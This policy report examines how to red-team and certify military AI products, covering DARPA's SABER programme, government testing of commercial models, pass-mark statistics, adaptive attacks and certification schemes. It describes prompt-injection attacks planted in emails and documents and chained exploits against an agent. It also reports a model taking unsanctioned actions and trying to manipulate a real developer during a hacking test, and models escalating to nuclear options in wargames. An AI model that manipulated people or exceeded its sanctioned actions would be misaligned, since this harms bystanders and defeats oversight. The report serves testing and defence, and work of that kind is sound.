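Testers can attack a general-purpose model or a product that does one job, such as an assistant that ranks reports of enemy sightings. Testing the general model costs less per customer, because every unit that uses the model can read the result. But an intelligence officer can't learn from that test whether an enemy could push an invented convoy to the top of the assistant's list. Before a purchase, testing the specific product is more useful, and the ministry should be able to state the product's use in a sentence, such as "The assistant ranks incoming reports for an analyst, who decides which to pass on."

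The choice of adversary determines how hard the testers try. The assistant's adversary might be a foreign intelligence service that can spend months feeding in reports through several sources and practising on the same commercial model. Leaving out disloyal insiders would make the test cheaper, but the result should not then be cited as evidence about insiders.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has made these choices for its SABER programme, which aims to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. The programme targets autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that they could manipulate an AI system through its inputs, but they have mostly tested such attacks in controlled conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of these systems in battle therefore "remain largely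 unknown". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had focused too much on the model. SABER's team can also target the sensors, the data and the surroundings.

The plan runs for about two years. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months with four exercises on ground vehicles, another nine months with four exercises on drones, and a final stage for writing down the methods. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes generative models, so SABER would not cover the sighting assistant or any chatbot. In May 2026, one contractor, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results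 yet.

### Agreeing what testers may see

Testers with only the public interface work under the same conditions as an ordinary attacker. Giving them a version of the system with weaker safeguards, or the developer's internal documents, lets them find more in the same time.

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems with unusually deep access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the British testers received for their work on biological misuse: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)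 describes tests on model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, which let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences.

The objection is that real attackers lack this inside access, and OpenAI says that some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. Giving testers this access also exposes the developer's secrets to more people. But an enemy may capture military equipment or recruit someone who built it, so a ministry should not rely on the design staying secret. SABER plans to test at four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. If testers with the documents needed two days to fool the sighting assistant and testers without them needed ten, secrecy would delay an attacker by about eight days.

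The right settings also depend on what the testers want to measure. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested several American models with their outer safeguards off to measure hacking ability, and with them on to measure resistance to misuse. A reader who didn't know which setting applied could misinterpret either result.

When testers get access also matters. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first letting the British institute test it, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* could not confirm this independently, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later test can still find problems, but too late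 for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. A ministry can write a delivery date for the test version into a purchase contract, which gives it a remedy that a tester relying on goodwill lacks.

### Finding the testers

SABER draws specialists from several contractors into one team. These specialists need a SECRET clearance to attend its exercises, which last at least seven days and take place on site. Uncleared researchers may be able to do some of the unclassified work between exercises. This arrangement protects secrets and allows long, difficult attacks, but it excludes most of the people who might notice something unexpected.

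The Pentagon's AI office took nearly the opposite approach in an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI testing. More than 200 military clinicians and health analysts tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias and used fictional patients, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'*. The participants reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The office planned to turn these into test datasets for future products and to write a guide so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, that offered a cash bounty.

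Clinicians can recognise a dangerous summary that a security expert would accept. But officials told DefenseScoop little about the findings. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether the 800 findings were hundreds of different flaws or a few flaws that many people ran into.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes opening red-team exercises to the public. It cites complaints that developers' own red teams know too much about the system they are testing, favour the company's categories of harm over those its users would name, and are not diverse enough. A pilot with NIST in autumn 2024 was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three models serving as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise on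 office software. A third exercise, in Singapore, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries.

A ministry can't invite the public to attack a secret targeting system, but it could run an open contest on a harmless stand-in and sponsor the best performers for a security clearance. For the sighting assistant, a sensible team would combine those performers with analysts who have handled informants' reports and an expert on the enemy's methods of deception. No one on the team should work for the developer.

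### Fixing the number of trials and the pass mark

Suppose the parties count it as a failure when a planted report reaches the assistant's top twenty. The testers plant 300 reports, chosen at random from an agreed range, and none gets through. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

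(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound, so testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%. At ten minutes of expert time per trial, that takes 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for a bound of 1%.

Whether the extra 450 hours are worthwhile depends on how the system will be used. If the enemy plants ten false reports a day, a 1% failure rate lets one reach the analyst about every ten days, and a 0.1% rate about every hundred days. A commander has to decide which rate is acceptable.

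If testers require zero failures, they can also reject good products. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the 300-trial test 26% of the time. If the testers run 473 trials and allow one failure, they still get an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and the same assistant passes 92% of the time. Developers will therefore find the longer test easier to accept.

The parties have to set these numbers before testing, because allowing retries makes a pass weaker evidence. A product with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If the developer can resubmit it unchanged up to ten times, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. Testers who stop early because the results look good, or who decide afterwards that a failure didn't count, weaken the test in the same way.

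The trials must also be independent. If the testers write 30 false stories and submit each one ten times, they run 300 trials. But if the assistant treats a story the same way every time, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the bound is 9.5%.

The assistant must also meet a second pass mark, for usefulness, by ranking nine in ten real launchers in the top twenty. Without this requirement, a product could avoid promoting false reports by giving every report the lowest rank.

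Small samples are enough for some purposes. In May 2026 the British institute reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos model had completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the attempts are treated as independent, these results are consistent with true success rates of 26% to 88% for the first attack and 7% to 65% for the harder one. Ten attempts at each were enough to prove that the model can carry out both attacks, which may be all a government needs to know about a dangerous ability, but they would be far too few to show that a product is reliable.

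### When the adversary adapts

All these bounds describe the average over the reports the testers happened to draw, but an enemy doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of false report, and one of them always fools the assistant. Testers who pick a kind at random in each of 300 trials have a 74% chance of missing it. If they do, they will report, correctly, that the average failure rate is probably below 1%, even though an enemy who finds the one kind that works will succeed every time.

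The enemy can also keep trying, so a 1% chance of success per attempt adds up, as does the risk of leaks from early-access partners.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows why testing with a fixed set of attacks is not enough. CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack the model by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working on. It started with 31 publicly known attacks, used one set of cases to find the best attack for each situation, and measured the success rate on a separate set. None of the attacks succeeded, so the model would have had a perfect score if CAISI had stopped there. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That comparison is rough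 because it covered only one task and one route of attack, with five runs per model.

A joint exercise therefore needs both a fixed test set and an adaptive campaign. The fixed set gives a failure rate and lets testers compare products. The adaptive campaign measures how much work a skilled attacker needs. A product might pass if experts with full access to the documents have no success in 200 hours of combined work. A pass doesn't give the probability of a successful attack, and an attacker could still succeed with more time. SABER's main measure rates the red team's effectiveness, taking into account the computing power it uses.

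### Attacking, grading and repairing

To contain attacks by AI agents, a joint exercise needs a network with no route to the outside world and somebody with the authority to stop a run. In July 2026 the British institute ran 122 hacking trials with seven models on imitation corporate networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In one case, a version of Mythos 5 without safety filters tried to manipulate a real software developer.

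Testers should grade each finding by the harm it could do, how often the attack works, how much effort it takes and what access it requires. For the assistant, it is an emergency if an attacker with no inside knowledge can get a false report into the top twenty in half of all attempts. If the same result requires internal documents and six weeks of work, the ministry might accept a slower repair.

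CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how easily testers can underrate a finding. In July 2025 CAISI's staff found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Graders should therefore review minor findings together before closing any of them.

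From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the British institute's testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained the programs that detect misuse. By the end, beating the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

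Anthropic reports similar work on its own misuse filters. After one finding, it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking the single attack. A quick patch protects users immediately, while a redesign takes longer but can block a whole family of attacks. A developer will usually need both for a serious flaw in a system already in service.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. UK AISI and NIST confirm the work and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither post gives the number of attempts, so an outsider can't work out how much safer the products became.

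After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack, try variants that the developer has not seen, and rerun the ordinary tests. A developer might stop the false convoys by pushing every informant's report down the list, which would also hide real launchers. The 300 clean trials also have to start again, because they were run on the old version. SABER does not include this stage. Its teams will give feedback to the people defending the vehicles, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope.

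### Reporting, including from classified tests

The developer needs the full findings to fix the problems, and cleared officials need them to decide whether to buy the system. Other members need a prompt warning about any weakness their own products may share. The public doesn't need details of the attacks but should learn what the testers examined, what access they had, how many times they ran the tests and what they found. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 gives most of this information.

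According to press reports, CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its test results. The Republican senator Ted Budd responded with a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible, partly so that American businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2 less than two weeks later, so any ban was not complete.

Classified tests are harder to judge. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, tells agencies to share their assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers "as appropriate", which does not guarantee a developer its own result. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the review leaves out open models. As of early December 2026, neither those agencies nor CAISI, whose May agreements also allow classified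 testing, appears to have published a result from such a test. The agencies could, without helping attackers, publish how many models they had tested and how many had needed repairs, which would give outsiders some idea of whether the tests find anything.

### Whether language models favour escalation

An AI adviser can be dangerous even when no adversary is interfering with it, for example if it tends to recommend force. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions from negotiation to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and none became more peaceful during a game.

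Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred but were rare.

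Deadlines greatly changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third with one. A ministry that tested an adviser only in scenarios without deadlines could badly misjudge it. However, each model played only twelve games against its rivals, and the instruction to lead a country in a contest may itself encourage a model to fight.

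*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more mixed results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers with either nuclear option ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, whose nuclear answers were nearly all threats. Gemini chose both nuclear use (1.9% of its answers) and no escalation (58%) more often than any other model.

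The answers also varied when the testers asked a model the same question five times with the options shuffled, and all five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the testers added to the prompt that the country's survival was in danger and a nuclear strike was possible.

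How much language models escalate therefore depends partly on the test. They have escalated a lot in long games against an opponent, but their answers to single questions range from restraint to nuclear threats, depending on the model, the country and the wording. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether 8% is too high or 23% is reasonable. Comparing the models' answers with people's would help. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

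A joint test of a crisis adviser should borrow their precautions by repeating every question, shuffling the options, changing the countries and varying the pressure. It should also count scenarios rather than answers, as Jensen and colleagues do, because testers learn little about one scenario from 100 answers to another. The test should use current models, since developers had already released successors to several of the models in both studies by July 2026.

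### What a consortium can add

A single ministry or developer could carry out most of the steps above. A consortium's first advantage is a shared library of tests. *ARMOR 2025*, which tests 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, would be a natural starting point. But developers can train on published questions, so the consortium also needs a private set. The makers of GLM-5.2 placed it between two recent versions of Claude Opus on standard coding tests, but CAISI measured it well below an older version on its own private test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform also offers exclusive test data.

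The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that testing an advanced model can cost millions of dollars, and proposes an extra $10 million for the Pentagon's work. It also recommends separate tests for different regions and missions. Few small suppliers could pay for this testing on their own.

The second advantage is that buyers can compare models from different developers, even if the models were not all tested on the same tasks. CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale. A model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model whose ability is one point higher than the difficulty solves it 73% of the time. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 sets of tests. But a single score can hide a particular weakness, so a buyer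 still needs separate results for the tasks it plans to use the model for.

A consortium can also check for shared weaknesses, which no developer can discover by testing only its own product, by trying an attack that worked on one member's product against all the others. Suppose a headquarters compares the rankings of three assistants to catch mistakes, and each is fooled by 1% of false reports. If the assistants fail independently, one false report in a million fools all three, but this rises to one in a hundred if they run on the same underlying model and fail on the same reports.

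Members can also share remedies. Anthropic and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could use it.

Joint red-team tests do not replace a military's own operational testing, in which ordinary units use the complete system in realistic conditions. A consortium's experts don't know how a tired analyst will treat the assistant's list, or what happens when jamming delays half the reports. The armed force has to find that out by testing the analyst and the assistant as a team. SABER comes closer to operational testing than most exercises because it takes place in the field and measures whether attacks worsen the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle. The Pentagon's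 operational test office is a partner in the programme, which is a sensible way to pass the methods on.

### Signs of a test done for show

A small test can be honest if the testers say how small it was. A buyer should be suspicious when:

- The report gives the number of flaws found but not the number of attempts, or the number of testers but not the hours they worked.
- Nobody can produce a copy of the pass mark dated before the first trial.
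- The testers used only published attacks, or attacks that the developer had chosen.
- The report doesn't state which version they tested, or whether its safeguards were on.
- The developer announced a repair, but nobody repeated the attack afterwards.
- The product passed on its third attempt, and the report mentions only that one.
- The delivery date was so close that the developer had no time to fix anything.
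- No official can name a result that would have stopped the purchase.

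## Certifying safety and ethical conduct

Even with reliable test results, a ministry has to tell its units which product they may use, and for what. A certificate records that permission and the evidence for it. Few of the defence schemes for "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI issue one. Most either ask project teams to assess themselves or state principles and leave the testing to someone else.

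### What a certificate can cover

American aviation has separate certificates for parts, products and organisations. An engine design needs a type certificate, the aircraft design needs another, and the airline needs an operating certificate. All three must be in place before the airline can carry passengers on that aircraft.

A component certificate would cover the commercial language model inside the imagined assistant that ranks reports of missile launchers. Developers could cite the same certificate for many products, which keeps the cost of certification low. But the certificate would not cover anything the integrator adds, such as the second program that shortens each report and drops the word "unconfirmed".

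A system certificate covers the complete product in a stated use, which is what a commander needs to know about. It is also the narrowest kind of certificate and the quickest to go out of date. NATO's principles for military AI similarly call for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them throughout a system's life.

An organisational certificate covers how a developer works, for example whether it keeps records and makes somebody responsible for each risk. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company can hold this certificate for years while releasing models that the auditors never tested. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, 14 months before the Pentagon formally declared it a supply-chain risk. The two judgements are compatible, because the auditors had not examined whether the Pentagon could rely on Claude. Process certificates also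 have a discouraging record in the chemical industry, where they had no measurable effect on accidents.

A consortium should therefore issue system certificates, and accept the other two kinds only as part of the evidence.

### Turning principles into tests

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Governable" means that a system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

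This wording is too loose for any product to fail. Somebody has to decide who needs to understand what, and how quickly a person must be able to take over. An analyst using the ranking assistant needs to know where a report near the top of the list came from. After a mistaken strike, an investigator needs to see the list as the analyst saw it. If the ranking goes wrong, the analyst must be able to turn it off and keep working. The figures below are illustrative.

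| | Traceable | Governable |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | From any entry in the top twenty, an analyst can open the original report and see its source, its arrival time and the software version that ranked it. The system stores every list as displayed. | An analyst can replace the ranking with a plain list in order of arrival, without losing any reports. The system warns the analyst when its data or rankings look abnormal. |
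| **Test** | Analysts who did not help build the product trace 300 entries picked at random from a week's trial. Investigators rebuild 50 past lists from the logs alone. | Testers switch the ranking off 300 times, including under overload and on a failing network. They also introduce 50 faults, such as a dead feed, a wrong clock or a flood of copied reports. |
| **Threshold** | Analysts trace all 300 entries within two minutes each, and all 50 rebuilt lists match. | The plain list appears within ten seconds every time, with no report missing. The system warns of at least 45 faults within five minutes, including every dead feed. |
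| **Evidence to file** | The method of random selection, the timings, the logs and every failed attempt. | Recordings of the drills, counts of reports before and after, the list of faults and the time of each warning. |

These tests cover the software, but both principles also depend on people. An analyst may not realise that the assistant judges how plausible a report looks and cannot check whether it is true. A further test could give 20 trained analysts a shift in which the ranking starts to go wrong after an hour. At least 18 should notice and switch it off within ten minutes. Because the sample is small, 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of only 72%. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends measuring human-machine teams in this way wherever errors could be lethal, and cites research that found surprising gaps between people, AI and the two working together.

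The certifier should rely on the logs for traceability, even if a developer offers the easier alternative of having the assistant explain each ranking in a sentence. Analysts may find these explanations convenient, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the ranking.

Some thresholds are moral choices rather than engineering ones. Suppose the assistant ranks reports in a minority language too low because it translates them badly. Ranking them all higher might bring more real launchers to the analyst's attention, but also more false ones, and someone could die because of a missed launcher or a false one. In *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid notes a similar trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate.

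Value-based engineering is one method for handling ethical choices in design. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) covers it in its chapter on ethics. Designers first ask the people whom a system will affect what they value, then rank those values and derive technical requirements from them. The international standard for the method is ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The method is harder to apply in war, because the people most affected by a targeting mistake live on the other side of the front line and designers are unlikely to consult them.

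### A worked certificate

The assistant's certificate could fit on one page, with the details in a classified annex:

- **Product:** Ranking assistant, version 4.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of its model, instructions and settings.
- **Permitted use:** Ordering written reports in English and Arabic for a trained analyst, who reads the original before passing anything on.
- **Uses not covered:** Nominating targets, estimating civilian casualties, or sending reports to another program without an analyst.
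- **Data:** Reports from patrols, drone operators and informants, in the formats used in the test.
- **Results:** The assistant ranked nine in ten real launchers in the top twenty. No planted report got through in 300 random trials or 200 hours of adaptive attack. It met the thresholds for traceability and governability.
- **Known weaknesses:** Rankings become unreliable when reports arrive more than six hours late.
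- **Not assessed:** Whether any weapon or strike is lawful.
- **Validity:** Twelve months, unless an update or an incident ends it sooner.
- **Signed by:** The head of testing, and the official who accepts the remaining risk.

Developers will probably dispute the list of weaknesses most, but an analyst at the end of a night shift needs it more than any other line.

The permitted use doesn't reopen the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because a certificate doesn't stop a commander from using the assistant to nominate targets. That job is outside the permitted use because nobody has tested the assistant for it, and the commander would be taking responsibility for an untested use. The ministry also helps to set the limit, so no supplier is vetoing a military operation.

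### Which updates should void it

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, deals with AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* summarises its terms, which refer to disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system. A certifier needs a definition of "material" that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. For the assistant, it could be:

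- **Void immediately:** a new or retrained model, another language or type of report, a new permission such as write access to the target database, the removal of a safeguard, or any use without an analyst.
- **Suspended until a partial retest:** new instructions to the model, a different way of finding or shortening reports, or a compressed version of the model that runs on smaller hardware.
- **Still valid, with a note in the log:** changes to the display's colours, or repairs to surrounding software that leave the fingerprint unchanged.

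Compression belongs in the middle group because it alters the numbers inside the model, even though developers may see it as a minor installation step. In a partial retest, the testers could run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 reports and investigate any launcher that dropped out of the top twenty. They should also repeat the strongest attacks from the original red-team test.

A strict retesting rule can leave units with an outdated model. If a supplier replaces its model every 60 days and a full retest takes 45, the certified version is the newest for only 15 of every 60 days. Units will be tempted to install the uncertified version, especially if it fixes a security flaw. The purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to support the certified version until the retest is over. For an urgent fix, the ministry could allow the new version for two weeks if analysts see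 the ranked and unranked lists side by side.

A certificate can also become unreliable while the software stays the same, because the enemy learns a new trick or informants begin to write differently. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no consensus on how often to retest a system in service, and recommends that the Pentagon study the question. The European Defence Agency paper recommends relying more on runtime assurance, or monitoring a system while it works. Officers could check the assistant's rankings each week against what later turned out to be true, though in a war they may not find out for months, if ever.

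### The schemes that exist

NATO came closest to planning a certificate of this kind. Its defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, and the board started work on a responsible-AI certification standard on 7 February 2023. The standard was meant to be ready by the end of 2023 and to turn NATO's principles into concrete checks, particularly for governability, traceability and reliability, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

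The standard doesn't appear to have been issued. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation by a NATO adviser, lists standards and toolkits as part of the board's job but mentions no finished standard. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still planned to develop a "baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification. NATO's page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, records that the work began in 2023 but not that it was completed. McDermid also describes the certification framework as still in development. An unpublished version may exist, but industry could not build to it.

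Even a finished standard would have had limited force. Under the board's terms, NATO's own bodies must comply with it "once issued", but member countries may choose whether to use the board's toolkits, according to NATO. Meanwhile, the alliance has put more visible effort into adopting technology quickly. In 2025 its leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. The plan also promises NATO "standards of approval", and a test range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. Either could eventually supply part of what the missing certificate was meant to provide.

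The Pentagon has a directive and a toolkit, the AI Assurance Toolkit, which comes from its AI office, CDAO, and appears to be the 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit under a new name. It helps teams assess their own projects against the ethical principles at any stage of development. Lawyers, buyers and users can take part, which makes it a good way to prepare a file for a certifier. But a team that is already late has a strong incentive to rate its own work generously, and the Federation of American Scientists says the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks to check such answers against.

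Directive 3000.09 is stricter, but it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It mainly requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Some systems also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". After the directive was revised in 2023, Breaking Defense examined a Pentagon statement which implied that no programme had so far needed to go through the review, either because none qualified or because those that did had received waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, including its reason and expected duration, according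 to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive and requires a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version. The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes a more moderate position and calls for an update. Congress may also intervene. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, according to the Arms Control Association's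 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Britain's defence ministry published its equivalent, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), in November 2024. It covers AI in general, a much wider range of systems, so a ranking assistant would fall under it. It is binding inside the ministry, makes senior officers responsible for AI in their part of defence, and requires teams to manage ethical risks throughout a system's life. A consortium could take over much of this work, but the ministry enforces the rules on itself, and a supplier can't earn a certificate under them.

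*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 Australian research report, offers more practical tools: a checklist, a matrix for recording ethical risks and who deals with them, and, for riskier projects, a legal and ethical assurance plan that the contractor would write. That plan is close to the evidence file a certifier needs. The report was not official policy when it was published.

IEEE CertifAIEd, from the engineering association IEEE, qualifies as ethical certification because outside assessors examine the product. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These suit a bank's loan software or a city's chatbot, but they do not address whether a system complies with the law of war or can withstand false reports planted by an enemy. A defence consortium could use the same procedure with its own criteria.

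The European Defence Agency's white paper came from a working group of ministries, companies and researchers, and describes itself as "food for thought". Ten of its 16 listed authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. It recommends a shared risk framework and a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI in defence. Both would be useful, but the agency has not created a certificate based on them.

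| Scheme | What it examines | Who judges | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI Assurance Toolkit | AI projects | The project team | Available; voluntary self-assessment |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Revision due in September, apparently unpublished |
| JSP 936 | AI across British defence | The ministry | Published in 2024; binding inside the ministry |
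| NATO certification standard | AI and data projects | Not settled publicly | Due in 2023, apparently never issued |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Trustworthy AI in general | Nobody; it makes recommendations | Published in May 2025 |
| Australian method | Defence AI projects | Project team and contractor | Research report, not official policy when published |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product's ethical properties | Outside assessors | Operating, with civilian criteria |
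| ISO/IEC 42001 | A developer's management of AI | Outside auditors | Operating |

None of the eight would give the assistant what it needs, which is a public standard for military use and an outside judge of the whole product. A consortium could combine the Australian evidence file with IEEE's outside assessors and the scope of JSP 936. (Developers must not be able to shop around for an easier certifier.)

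### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia and most NATO members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its armed forces review weapons under their own policy. The American law on waivers also adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's reporting on lethal autonomous weapons.

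A consortium cannot take over the legal review of weapons, because that duty belongs to the state. If a consortium approved an unlawful weapon, the state that used it would still be responsible. Allies may also reach different conclusions about the same weapon, since they have joined different treaties and interpret some rules differently. For example, a country that has banned anti-personnel mines may have to reject a mine-laying drone that its ally can lawfully buy. The lawyers also need to know how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and a ministry may not want to share this with a body whose members include foreign companies. Those companies would also be helping to judge whether their own products are lawful.

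The consortium can provide evidence for legal reviews. A lawyer assessing an autonomous gun needs to know how often, and under what conditions, it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Engineers can measure that, and the consortium's tests may be the best source of this data. Whenever an update voids a certificate, the ministry should also tell its legal reviewers, who may have to decide whether the modified weapon counts as new.

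The ranking assistant might escape legal review, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether software that sorts reports is a "means or method of warfare". A cautious ministry would review it anyway if its output can influence what the armed forces attack. A favourable review would not make every later strike lawful. For each strike, the commander must still check that the target is military, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and that the attackers have taken feasible precautions.

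### The safety-engineering critique

The AI safety researchers who write tests like these face a serious objection from safety engineering, the discipline behind nuclear and aviation safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have adopted that discipline's terms while loosening their meaning, a practice the paper calls "safety revisionism". A certificate that used the loosened terms would make a system appear to meet standards that nobody had applied to it.

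In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't cause an intolerable risk of harm, which depends on where and how people use it. AI developers often use "safety" to mean other things, such as whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities. Those questions matter, but a model can pass tests of both and still misidentify a school as a naval facility.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the term "safety case" has also changed meaning. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case must show that the system meets it. They criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to set that level, and Anthropic's policy for making claims about avoiding "large-scale catastrophe"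 without a measurable threshold.

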